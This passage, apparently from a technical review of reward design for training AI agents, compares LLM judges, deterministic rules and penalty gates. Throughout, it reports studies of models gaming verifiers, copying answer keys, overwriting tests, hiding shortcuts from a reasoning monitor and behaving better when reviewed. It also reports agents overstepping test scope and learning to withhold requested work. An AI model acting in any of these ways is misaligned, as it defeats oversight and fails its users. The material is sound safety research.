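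Luo and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, giving a reward only if the code worked and every action in the rollout was necessary. After 12 rounds, the model did no less unnecessary checking. In 71% of the groups without a stated limit, every rollout received the same reward, usually because they all contained unnecessary checks. The penalty was correct, but GRPO learns by comparing rewards within a group, so the model could learn nothing from these groups.

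They had more success training on individual decisions. They took a successful rollout, found its first unnecessary check, and sampled new actions from that point until the model made a better choice. They then trained the model to prefer that choice over the unnecessary check, which lowered the share of runs with unnecessary checking from 70.3% to 58.9% on software projects not used in training. Training on pairs from random points in the rollouts lowered it only to 67.7%. The method also needed pairs in which the mistake was skipping a required check, because without them the training data would fit "check less" as well as "check as much as the task needs".

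So the model learned something about unstated limits that carried over to new projects, but it still did too much in more than half of the runs. The test used the same type of over-action as the training, so we don't know whether the model became more careful about other kinds, such as deleting files.

### Behaving differently under review

None of these three studies tested whether the agents would behave well when they thought nobody was checking. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) examines this question. Its researchers trained models in three environments, each with a policy document saying that people might review the session and that a violation could halt the model's deployment. Following the policy always earned the highest reward, and every training episode was monitored, so a model that behaved well only under monitoring got no more reward than one that always behaved well. Even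 so, training could make models' behaviour depend more on whether someone was watching.

In one example, the model had to recommend a plan to a nonprofit organisation and had identified the free plan as the right one. Its written reasoning noted that a reviewer was present, then compared the harm of overcharging the customer with the harm to future customers if reviewers took the model out of service. Its reason for following the policy depended on the reviewer being present.

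A less worrying explanation is that the model reasoned about reviews simply because it had read in the document that they had consequences. The result might be weaker in an environment that never mentioned reviews. But it still shows that a reward can be correct on every training episode without determining what the policy will do outside them.

### How twelve verdicts can remove a category

The remaining evidence is indirect because none of it comes from training agents to avoid over-actions. The most detailed study, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), examines what a policy carries over from its grader to new questions.

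In 814 runs, the researchers used GRPO to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. The graders included an answer key, five small open judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose mistakes the researchers chose. Each run used 750 training questions.

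Training on verdicts about single answers had little effect on new questions. When a lenient judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question. On the training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the policy trained on their verdicts 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Even training with graders that had the correct answers improved only about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

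A policy did learn to abstain on a whole category of questions when the judge rejected most of its correct answers there. At its normal setting, the small Qwen judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies it trained never learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the judge's cut-off to above 98%, so that it accepted only the 35% of answers it rated most likely to be correct. It now rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, despite giving that answer a 96% chance of being correct. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals that it had known before. It still answered almost all questions about the capitals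 of present-day countries.

To test whether those 12 verdicts were responsible, the researchers copied each judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only those 12. The table shows the share of known former-state capitals that each policy then refused to name. The strict list copies a judge that accepted 35% of answers, and the lenient list copies one that accepted as many as the answer key.

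| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama, strict list | Qwen, strict list | Llama, lenient list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | – |
| 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

The policy also went further than its judge, turning a difference of degree into something close to a rule. Llama refused between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

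The policy could still name the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused. The usual measurements, accuracy and overall refusal rate, didn't reveal the problem because they were about the same for a policy trained with equally many random rejections. The two policies differed in which questions they refused. Replacing the judge with a majority vote of five judges didn't help, because all five had the same uncertainty.

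Some of the effect comes from strictness alone. With enough random rejections to make the policy abstain equally often, Llama still lost 50% of the capitals and Qwen lost 19%. The rest of the effect comes from which answers the judge rejected.

### Would an agent lose a category of actions?

For an agent, the equivalent of "I don't know" is leaving an action undone. In a set of 750 office tasks where the user asks for an email in only 12, a judge could wrongly mark 11 of those emails as over-actions, and its overall false alarm rate would still look excellent because the mistakes affect fewer than 2% of the tasks. But if agents learn as Llama did, a policy trained on those verdicts might stop sending emails even when asked, which would raise its restraint score even though it could still write them.

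Yu's agent did something similar with calendar events, so there is some evidence for the analogy. A developer can check for the problem before training by giving the judge authorised uses of each tool and counting its false alarms separately for each tool. Yue and Vance recommend the same check for different types of question.

One exception in their results was the form of an answer, which carried over to new questions, unlike the facts in it. Training with a grader that favoured long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs. This suggests that an agent could learn to look restrained by adding a closing line such as "I contacted nobody else", which is also a matter of form and can be added to any task.

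There are good reasons to doubt that the main result would be as strong for agents. With a trivia question, the policy has little besides the category to help it predict whether the grader will accept its answer, so the category is an easy cue to learn. A user's request contains much more information about what the user wants, and Shen's policy learned to use that information. The rewards also differ. "I don't know" always earned half a point, whereas an agent that withholds a requested email usually loses the points for sending it. Yue and Vance tried to extend their result to a task about refusing requests, but the attempt was inconclusive because the judges' rejections didn't cluster by category.

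The most charitable interpretation is that the policy did what it was rewarded for. The judge rejected nearly all answers to one kind of question, and saying "I don't know" to those questions earned a higher reward.

### Penalising the words instead of the action

A policy can also respond to a penalty by changing what the grader reads. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

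The second figure is a share of the shortcuts, not of all the model's attempts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during the run. If the shortcuts themselves increased by that much, the model took more of them while talking about them far less: for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent.

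In a comparable run whose grader could no longer see the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the penalised run. Training makes penalised words less likely, so the model may have stopped without intending to deceive. The rise in shortcuts could also be ordinary reward hacking that would have happened without the penalty. The run was also small and not part of any production model.

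If a judge detects uninvited emails by reading the agent's explanation of its actions, the penalty falls partly on the explanation, and an agent can escape it by sending the email without discussing it. If the check uses only the log of tool calls, the agent can't avoid the penalty by changing its explanation.

### Does a good judgment lead to a good action?

An agent that can explain why an action is forbidden might still take it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Says Block, Still Acts*, using three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model the same scenario in two forms, one asking whether an action should be allowed or blocked and the other asking it to choose among several tool calls. In some cases, a model correctly judged that the policy blocked an action but still preferred that action to the alternatives.

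The models may have lost track of the policy when choosing. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect unsafe actions from a model's internal activity during judgment, then applied it to the activity during the choice. It scored between 0.76 and 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so information about which actions were unsafe was still present when the models chose.

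The researchers then altered the models' internal activity directly. A change that reliably pushed a model's judgment towards "block" had only 1.0% to 3.6% as much effect on its choice of action as a change designed to alter that choice. Rewarding an agent for correct statements about what it is allowed to do could therefore improve those statements without changing its actions much.

Judgments may still affect actions in some cases. In the Mistral model, when the alteration switched the written verdict from one label to the other, the preferred action also changed strongly. The experiment measured preferences among fixed options rather than what an agent did over a whole task, and none of the models had just trained on penalties for over-actions. Such training might strengthen the connection between judgment and action.

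Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, found a related gap without looking inside the model. An agent asked for a bank balance, for example, might also retrieve the transaction history. They had agents justify each planned tool call from the user's request and removed the calls that lacked a justification, which cut unnecessary access to private data by 43%. Asking for justifications without removing any calls did much less. The agents could often tell which calls they didn't need, but this helped mainly when those calls were removed for them. The benchmark is strict, though, because it counts anything beyond the literal request as excess, including extra information that some users would welcome.

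### Does an agent hold back only when it suspects a test?

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 overstepped during a UK AI Security Institute test of models' hacking abilities by submitting malicious code to a real software project. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. The test conditions were deliberately permissive, with internet access on and the filters against cyber misuse off.

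Good behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret. For example, a newer model might overstep less often under the same conditions, but also mention more often that it is being tested.

The worrying interpretation is that the model learned to behave well when it suspects a test, in which case its better record would be weak evidence of how it acts elsewhere. But the model would be right to suspect one, and a more capable model should be better at noticing tests. It could also have become more restrained for unrelated reasons at the same time as it became better at noticing them.

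Models that believe they are being tested are not always more careful, either. Anthropic described four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, after being told they were in a simulation with no internet access. Believing that nothing was real may have made them more reckless. To find out how this belief affects a particular model, researchers would need to keep the task the same, change only whether the model thinks it is a test, and compare how often it oversteps.

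## When can a deterministic rule replace the judge?

The main reason to replace a judge with a deterministic rule is that code can check an agent's logged actions without reading its explanations. Deterministic rules have worked well in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for its R1 model in early 2025. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lean4AgenticRL* that such training can teach a model to reason without a learned reward model.

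Rules make mistakes too, and a rule makes the same mistake every time. Random errors mainly slow learning down, but systematic ones can stall it or make it collapse, according to research that *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites. A rule therefore isn't safe to train on just because it contains no model's opinion. It can take over a criterion when five conditions hold:

- The violation shows in the logged actions or the final state.
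- Someone can list what counts as a violation before training starts.
- The log covers every way of committing it.
- Legitimate work rarely triggers the rule.
- The policy can't edit the check or read the answers behind it.

### Scoring what the agent did

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) built a training environment in which an agent defends a company's network. The agent can search logs, read emails and contain an attack by isolating a computer, blocking a web domain or resetting a user's account. It over-acts when it contains the wrong target, such as a healthy server that customers depend on. Each scenario lists the right targets, so code can check every containment action the agent executes. The agent's written report doesn't affect that part of the score.

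The reward adds up four parts, all computed by code.

| Part | Points |
|---|---|
| Identifying the attack | +1 per correct detail, −0.5 per detail left unknown |
| Containment | +1 per correct action, −0.5 per wrong one, up to a cap |
| Resisting planted instructions | −2 when a tool call uses a detail, such as a domain name, found only in text the attacker planted |
| Efficiency | −0.1 per step |

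These points still make it worthwhile to guess. If a containment action has probability *p* of being right, its average value is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.5p − 0.6

This is positive whenever *p* is above 0.4, so the agent gains by isolating a server that is probably healthy. Once the penalties reach their cap, another wrong action lowers the reward by only the 0.1 deducted for the step.

Barnes ran four models on 40 scenarios.

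| Model | Average reward | Runs with a wrong containment | Share of right targets contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.46 | 97% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 | 3.35 | 97% | 100% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 2.99 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.76 | 72% | 85% |

The most restrained model earned the lowest reward, partly because it also missed more real targets. The code correctly detected wrong containments, but the scoring still made them worthwhile.

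Barnes also trained a small Qwen model on this reward. The trained model contained a wrong target in 70% of runs and contained only 47.5% of the right targets. Barnes concludes that it learned to act less often but not more accurately. Barnes compares it with Sonnet 4.5 rather than with the same Qwen model before training, so it's hard to tell what the training changed.

### What goes on the list, and what reaches the log

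A deterministic rule catches only the cases its author anticipated. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes PROCTOR, which automatically rewrites the prompts of agents that review contracts and other documents. One of its checks is meant to reject any rewrite that tells the agent to read files or run commands, but it searches for known phrasings, so the same instruction in unexpected words would pass.

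A rule that lists what is allowed is safer than one that lists what is forbidden. "No message to an unlisted recipient" covers people the rule's author never thought of, while "no message to clients" works only if the list of clients is complete. Listing what is allowed also causes more false alarms, because anything the author forgot to include counts as a violation.

The log also has to cover every route to the violation. A rule that inspects only the email tool would miss a calendar invitation with a note in it, or a script that contacts the mail server directly. In Qu and colleagues' benchmark, the command-line log missed edits that agents made with built-in tools. Such gaps are worse in training, because penalizing emails but not calendar notes can teach the policy to switch to calendar notes.

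Checking the final state avoids some of this, because comparing every file before and after a run catches a change whichever tool made it. But the comparison can't show whether the agent read a private file or sent something outside the system, so most restraint rules also need the log.

### Three criteria as code, and one that resists

The table shows how a developer might turn three restraint criteria into rules.

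| Criterion | What the code compares | What it could miss | What could trigger it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file changed outside a named folder | A fingerprint of every file before and after the run | A file the agent changed and then restored | Caches and logs that ordinary programs write elsewhere |
| No message to an unlisted recipient | Recipients in every call that can reach a person, against the task's list | People behind a mailing-list address | Someone the user clearly meant but the author left out |
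| No purchase above a limit | The total of all attempted orders, against the limit | A subscription whose later payments exceed it | Tax or delivery charges the user expected |

Whether these rules work depends on small details. If the code checked each order separately, two $60 orders would get past a $100 limit. If it counted only completed orders, it would miss attempts like the $5 million transfers in AgentAbstain, which failed only for lack of funds.

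The list of allowed recipients has to come from the task. "Cancel my Tuesday meeting" allows no messages, while "cancel my Tuesday meeting and let everyone know" allows messages to the attendees. Deciding who belongs on the list takes judgment, but a person can write it or check a model's draft before training begins, so the policy's wording can't influence it.

"Do not be presumptuous" is much harder to turn into code. Suppose the user asks the agent to cancel the meeting and tell the attendees. The agent emails the right people but adds that the user is sorry and will send the slides by Friday. The user never mentioned slides. The agent still passes all three rules, because it emailed only people on the list, changed no files and bought nothing.

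When an agent writes messages for a user, a list of forbidden phrases would miss most of the promises the user didn't ask for and flag some that the user did. A developer could instead measure something related, such as whether the agent asks a question before each message, but the agent could satisfy that by asking pointless questions. Narrowing the criterion to "makes no commitment the user didn't mention" makes it clearer what to look for, but a judge still has to read the message and compare its meaning with the request.

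### When legitimate work triggers the rule

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of the robot's work. Robometer gave successful attempts an average of 0.64 and attempts that opened the upper drawer instead 0.61, both well above the overall average of 0.32. Training therefore increased successes by about 10 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by about 11. A deterministic rule can also ruin training, even if it detects violations perfectly.

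The obvious rule is to give no reward if the robot moves anything the instruction didn't name. In one experiment, this rule allowed up to 1 mm of movement.

| Outcome, out of 512 attempts | Before training | After training with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the middle drawer | 88 | 25 |
| Opened the wrong drawer instead | 72 | 29 |
| Other failure | 352 | 458 |

The rule reduced wrong-drawer failures, but it reduced successes even more. The robot had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm in 85 of its 88 original successes, so the rule would have rewarded only three of them. A looser limit might have worked better, since the study counts a wrong-drawer failure only when the upper drawer moves more than 20 mm. Running the rule on those 88 successes before training would have revealed the problem, much as Yu recommended replaying an untrained agent's rollouts through a gate.

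The repair that worked kept Robometer as the judge but changed its input. After each attempt, code copied the simulation, returned the other drawers to their original positions in the copy, and rendered new images for Robometer to judge. Successes rose to about 160 out of 512 in each of three runs, and wrong-drawer failures ended between 72 and 92. For an office agent, the equivalent might be to delete any claims the agent makes about its own restraint before giving the transcript to the judge.

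*CriticHack* also offers a test for whether a judge needs this kind of help. Before training, a developer scores the untrained policy's attempts with the judge and checks whether violations score higher than the attempts they compete with, which on the drawer task are all the other attempts. If they do, training will probably make violations more common, for the same reason that accepted tricks become more common under the exponential formula. The test predicted the outcome correctly in all nine main studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training.

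### Keeping the check out of reach

A grader's accuracy doesn't matter if the agent can edit the grader. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) lists exploits that earlier work found models using in programming tasks, including overwriting the tests, replacing the scoring function and ending the program early to get a passing result.

Reading the answers can do as much damage. In Wahi's early runs, agents had file tools and worked in folders that still held results from previous evaluations. They opened these files, found the expected answer for their case and copied it. On 47 contract-analysis cases they scored 100%, compared with 68.1% when Wahi removed the file tools and the old results. The cheating runs scored 100% on each of six sets of cases, while the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

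A mistake in one of the 47 test cases exposed the cheating. The case required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, so the agent's perfect score meant it had seen the answers. Wahi now plants impossible cases, which he calls *canary cases*. They take little effort to add and can reveal a leak that nobody anticipated, although an agent that cheats selectively could fail them deliberately.

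PROCTOR changes prompts, not the model's parameters, so canaries need an extra precaution in reinforcement learning. They should trigger an alarm without counting toward the reward. If passing a canary earned reward, training would teach the policy to read the answer key.

### A rule can work as written and check the wrong thing

Helff and colleagues show that models can exploit a deterministic verifier without altering it. In their tasks, the model reads descriptions of trains, is told which ones are heading east, and has to give a general rule that explains why, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier runs the answer on the same trains and checks that every label is correct. A model can therefore pass by listing the labels ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound") instead of finding a general rule.

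On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano found a real rule about 3% of the time and passed by listing labels 184 times. The full GPT-5 passed that way once. Some answers made the list look like a rule by naming individual cars.

The fix was a stricter verifier that renamed the trains and cars and reran the same answer, so a general rule would still work but a list of names would not. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that differed only in which verifier set the reward. When the original verifier set it, the scores from the two verifiers began to diverge around step 250 and were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale by step 500. When the stricter verifier set it, the scores stayed together throughout. This is one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but it shows that training can teach a model to exploit a deterministic rule.

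A developer watching the reward would not have noticed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that even a complete training record does not help detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Someone has to check a sample of answers independently. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends looking for such flaws before training by testing the verifier on many deliberately varied inputs. This can uncover, for example, a checker that treats a program's printed output as proof that the program works.

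### Does an agent that does nothing pass?

An agent that does nothing breaks no rule against forbidden actions, so the reward also has to depend on finished work. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) cites a finding that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, an agent benchmark.

Their own benchmark has 300 tasks in business software, such as buying enough parts to fill customers' orders on time. A solver program works out the best solution to each task, and the instructions, the starting database and the verifier all come from the same specification. Of the 100 points, 25 are for meeting the constraints, 60 for finding the best solution and 15 for linking the records properly. The constraints include filling the orders and staying within supplier and stock limits. If the agent breaks any of them, it loses the other 75 points and keeps only partial credit for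 the constraints it met. A few serious violations reduce the whole score to zero.

Rana and Ivanov tested the verifier in two ways that would work for almost any rule. An agent that did nothing scored zero on all 300 tasks, and replaying the solver's solution earned full marks on every one. They also flag any run that appears to beat the best possible solution, since that would mean the specification or the verifier is wrong. The tests don't prove that the specification describes what a business wants, and nobody has yet reported training an agent on this reward.

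### Rules that reject correct answers

A rule can also be too strict. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared graders on 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to match automatically, for example because the same set of numbers can be listed in a different order. The last column shows the gap that remains for training if the errors are random.

| Grader | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
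|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: math_reward | 10.1% | 0.3% | 9.8 points |
| Rule: Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 37.0 points |
| Rule: math_verify | 68.4% | 0.0% | 68.4 points |
| Model trained to verify answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 43.2 points |
| Learned reward model, lenient cut-off | 91.7% | 46.4% | 45.3 points |

The best and worst graders were both rule-based. The three programs do the same job, but one recognised nearly seven times as many correct answers as another, so you can learn little about a check's usefulness from knowing that it is rule-based.

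A rule that rejects correct answers mostly wastes good attempts, but it can also teach the policy to avoid whatever the rule rejects. In mathematics, the policy might only learn to write answers in a fixed format. Under a restraint rule, it could learn not to send emails that users requested, much as Yu's agent stopped creating calendar events.

HERO, a method from Tao and colleagues, combines a rule with a learned reward model. The rule assigns each response to one of two bands, and the reward model ranks the responses within each band, so a rejected answer can't score above an accepted one, however highly the reward model scores it. With bands 0.2 wide, for example, rejected answers would score between −0.1 and 0.1 and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1.

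In tests on hard-to-check mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with both a rule and a reward model scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for the rule alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone. An LLM judge graded those tests. The rule-only run seems to have used the Math-Verify library, which accepted only 38.6% of correct answers, so a better rule might have narrowed the difference.

The bands limit the reward model less than they appear to. If the rule rejects all the responses in a group, their rewards differ by at most 0.2, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns these differences into full-sized advantages. The reward model alone then determines what the policy learns from that group. This helps when some of the rejected answers are correct, but it also exposes the policy to the reward model's mistakes.

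### Rules that stop an agent from going through the motions

Sometimes a judge is necessary but easy to satisfy with empty activity, which rules can block. Wang and colleagues trained coding agents with a reward for the final result, which tests check, and a smaller reward for completing each stage of the work, such as reproducing a bug. For the stages, code checks what it can and an LLM judge decides the rest. One stage requires the agent to repeatedly attempt a fix and retest, and an agent can fool the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything.

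The researchers therefore added six rules that penalise individual steps:

- running the same command three times in a row
- running a command again in the same stage when nothing has changed
- commands that do nothing or only wait
- shell commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- any step before the last that takes no action

The rules can only subtract points. If avoiding repetition earned a bonus, the agent could collect it by adding harmless steps.

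The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for 30 steps with and without these rules. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the model solved 44.0% before training, 49.4% after training without the rules, and 56.0% after training with them. Training without the rules made the kinds of repetition they target 66.8% more common. Because the benchmark grades solutions with tests, the higher score can't come from fooling the judge. The near-absence of the six listed behaviours is weaker evidence, since the rules directly penalised them and the agent may have found other ways to appear productive. The rules could also penalise useful work, such as waiting for a slow program to finish.

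The framework's rewards could seem more certain than they are because it uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Language models still write the formal description of the task, divide the work into stages and decide many of the facts that Lean then combines. A rule that uses a judge's verdict as an input inherits the judge's errors. In an audit with Claude Fable 5.1, 4.8% of the stage rewards were wrong.

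### Whose decision is final?

In PROCTOR, an LLM judge can't overrule a deterministic rule's rejection. One model proposes a change to a prompt, and code checks that the change is small, contains no instructions to use files or tools, and leaves the prompt in working order. The judge then reviews the change. The system applies it only if both the code and the judge accept it, then reruns the test cases and reverses the change if the pass rate falls.

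Suppose the judge accepts 20% of bad changes and the deterministic rule accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, only 2% of bad changes pass both. If the judge could override the rule, at least 20% would pass, and anyone submitting a bad change on purpose would only have to get it past the judge. Requiring both checks rejects more good changes. If each wrongly rejects 5% of them, together they reject almost 10%. The 2% estimate is also optimistic during training, because optimisation selects for whatever passes both checks.

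Wahi reports about 50 rounds of changes, 13 of which the automatic checks stopped or reversed. Six of those had passed both the code checks and the judge, and failed only when the system reran the test cases. One had cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reviewing a change was a poor substitute for measuring its effect, which is also a good reason to score an agent's actions instead of its plans.

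In one of the 13 failures, ordinary code became part of the reward by accident. In an early prototype, a model was rewriting the instructions of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to those of experts. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, and the surrounding code recorded each missing rating as a 3. A constant 3 was closer to the experts' ratings than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the placeholder version. Wahi lists this among the failures that the automatic checks stopped, but elsewhere reports that only a human audit caught it.

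Every check needs a sensible result for when it can't run. NVIDIA's example judge gives a reward of 0.5 when the judge's output contains neither of its labels, so a response that keeps the judge from producing a label gets a higher reward than one it rejects. *AgentOmnia* (2026), from Huawei Cloud, uses an LLM judge when a rule fails to run. This avoids an arbitrary default, but if the policy's output can crash the rule, the policy can learn to crash it so that the LLM judge grades the output instead. It would probably be safer to fail any rollout whose output crashes the check, and to discard a rollout when the environment itself broke.

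### Dividing the work

Wahi recommends letting code decide whatever it can check and leaving questions of meaning to the judge. For the meeting agent, code would check which events and files changed, who received messages and how much the agent spent. The judge would assess whether the message to the attendees was accurate and polite, and whether it promised anything on the user's behalf.

Code alone would leave too much unchecked. For example, a nonsense response can pass IFEval by avoiding commas and the letter "c". According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), earlier work countered this kind of cheating by adding a reward model or an LLM check of whether the response fulfils the instruction's intent, which takes extra memory and computing time.

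The agent can still exploit the judge's share of the reward. It might learn to write emails that the judge rates as polite but that irritate the people who receive them. However, it couldn't use an explanation to avoid the penalty for emailing someone who isn't on the list, because the code that checks recipients doesn't take the explanation as input.

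## Should a violation cancel the reward or reduce it?

Once a check has flagged an uninvited email, the developer still has to decide how much the email should cost. If *R* is the reward that the rollout's work would otherwise earn, a flagged rollout gets one of these instead:

- additive penalty: R − λ, where λ is a fixed number of points
- soft gate: g × R, where g is a factor between 0 and 1
- hard gate: 0

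A rollout that the check doesn't flag keeps R under all three. The rubric for the Tuesday meeting used an additive penalty. It subtracted 3 of 10 points for emailing the attendees, however well the agent did everything else.

### One group under each scheme

Suppose the user asks the agent to propose a new time for the meeting. Emailing the attendees is the quickest way to learn when they are free, but the user hasn't authorised it. The agent makes four attempts. Each cell of the table gives the reward, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

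| Rollout | No penalty | Penalty of 0.2 | Soft gate of 0.5 | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean | 0.7 (+0.30) | 0.7 (+0.73) | 0.7 (+1.39) | 0.7 (+1.44) |
| B: emails the attendees | 1.0 (+1.51) | 0.8 (+1.15) | 0.5 (+0.28) | 0 (−0.93) |
| C: clean | 0.4 (−0.90) | 0.4 (−0.52) | 0.4 (−0.28) | 0.4 (+0.42) |
| D: emails the attendees | 0.4 (−0.90) | 0.2 (−1.36) | 0.2 (−1.39) | 0 (−0.93) |

With a penalty of 0.2, B still has the highest reward. Halving B's reward puts it below A, but its advantage stays positive because GRPO compares each rollout with the group's average, not its best member. B's advantage turns negative only if its reward is multiplied by less than about 0.42 or the penalty is above 0.75.

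D's email has the opposite effect, with an advantage of −1.39 under the soft gate. If B's and D's emails were alike, the combined update would make such emails less likely. But if B asked when people were free and D just announced a change, the policy could learn to send emails like B's.

The hard gate makes both violations less likely, but it discards some information. B and D get the same advantage even though B did the task well and D did it badly, and C's mediocre work now counts as above average.

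Papers don't always use these names consistently. In *OG-Rank*, Singh, Barrett and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rank medical orders for clinicians, with GPT-5 scoring its answers on five aspects from −3 to +3. They call their rule for catastrophic safety failures a hard veto, but it is really an additive penalty, because it only sets the safety score to −3 within a weighted sum. With their weights, an answer that triggers the veto but is otherwise perfect gets 16.5 points, while a perfectly safe answer with the lowest score for the decision itself gets only 10.5.

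### How accurate does the check have to be?

The table assumes that the check makes no mistakes. A real one has a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *q*. Comparing the average rewards of B and A shows when violating still pays:

additive penalty: 1.0 − dλ > 0.7 − qλ

soft gate: 1.0 × [1 − d(1 − g)] > 0.7 × [1 − q(1 − g)]

hard gate: 1.0 × (1 − d) > 0.7 × (1 − q)

With a false alarm rate of 0.1, A averages 0.63 under a hard gate, so violating earns more reward whenever the check catches fewer than 37% of violations. With a soft gate of 0.5, the check must catch at least 67%. Under an additive penalty λ, violating earns more when d < q + 0.3/λ, where d is the detection rate and q is the false alarm rate. A penalty of 0.2 therefore fails even with perfect detection, while a penalty of 1 requires a detection rate of 40%.

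False alarms also have a break-even point, above which they teach an agent to withhold requested work. Suppose the user does ask for an email, and that sending it earns 1.0 while leaving it out earns 0.6 and never triggers the check. If the check wrongly flags a share *e* of authorised emails, a hard gate reduces the average reward for sending to 1 − *e*, so withholding becomes the better strategy once *e* exceeds 0.4.

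| Scheme | Violating stops paying when d exceeds | Sending a requested email stops paying when e exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.2 | never | never |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Soft gate of 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Hard gate | 0.37 | 0.40 |

A soft gate therefore tolerates more false alarms but fewer missed violations. It is probably easiest to justify when the check is good at catching violations but often flags legitimate work. The drawer rule in *CriticHack* was an extreme case of such false alarms and would have cancelled 85 of the robot's 88 original successes.

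An additive penalty can be harsher than a hard gate, because it can push the reward below zero. With a penalty of 3, the check needs to catch only 20% of violations. But a false alarm rate of just over 13% on requested emails would then teach the agent to withhold them. The large penalty also makes differences in the quality of the work count for much less. In the group above, A and C would get advantages of 1.09 and 0.88, although A's work is much better.

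Using the judges from Im's customer-service study as a hard gate shows how difficult these conditions are to meet. Without the policy document, B would average 0.82 and A 0.65 at GPT-4.1's error rates. At GPT-5.6 Sol's, B would average 0.55 and A 0.56, practically a tie. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the policy, B would get nothing and A only 0.19, so the order would be right but most good work would go unrewarded. These figures are rough because the sample is small.

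The required detection rate also rises as undetected violations earn more relative to clean rollouts. If the best clean rollout earned 0.2 instead of 0.7, a hard gate would need to catch 82% of violations.

An average detection rate can also hide a gap in the log, such as the unmonitored calendar notes. If 90% of violations are emails, of which the check catches 95%, and the rest are calendar notes, overall detection is about 86%, far above the break-even point. But a violation in a calendar note still earns the full reward of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for clean work, and a harsher gate wouldn't change that because the check doesn't detect the violation.

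### Do gates help in practice?

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes how a reward that adds its parts together can fail. Verma trained a search agent on the correctness of its answer, plus a bonus for using what it had retrieved, minus penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. By step 1,000 the training score was about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent could earn points for searching well without answering correctly. Verma then made the extra terms count only to the extent that the answer was correct. In an ablation, training without this change did worse.

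Three other papers compare a hard gate with a milder alternative. *H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) does so for mathematical proofs, *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) for general writing requests, and *HybridResearcher* (Yoon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) for questions that need both a database and the web.

| Study | What closes the gate | What decides | Hard gate | Milder or no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
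| Tu and colleagues | A wrong proof | LLM judge | 45.65% of problems solved | 41.30% with a soft gate, 39.13% with none |
| Li and colleagues | A trick that exploits a criterion's wording | LLM judge | 82.9 on InfoBench | 80.8 with averaging |
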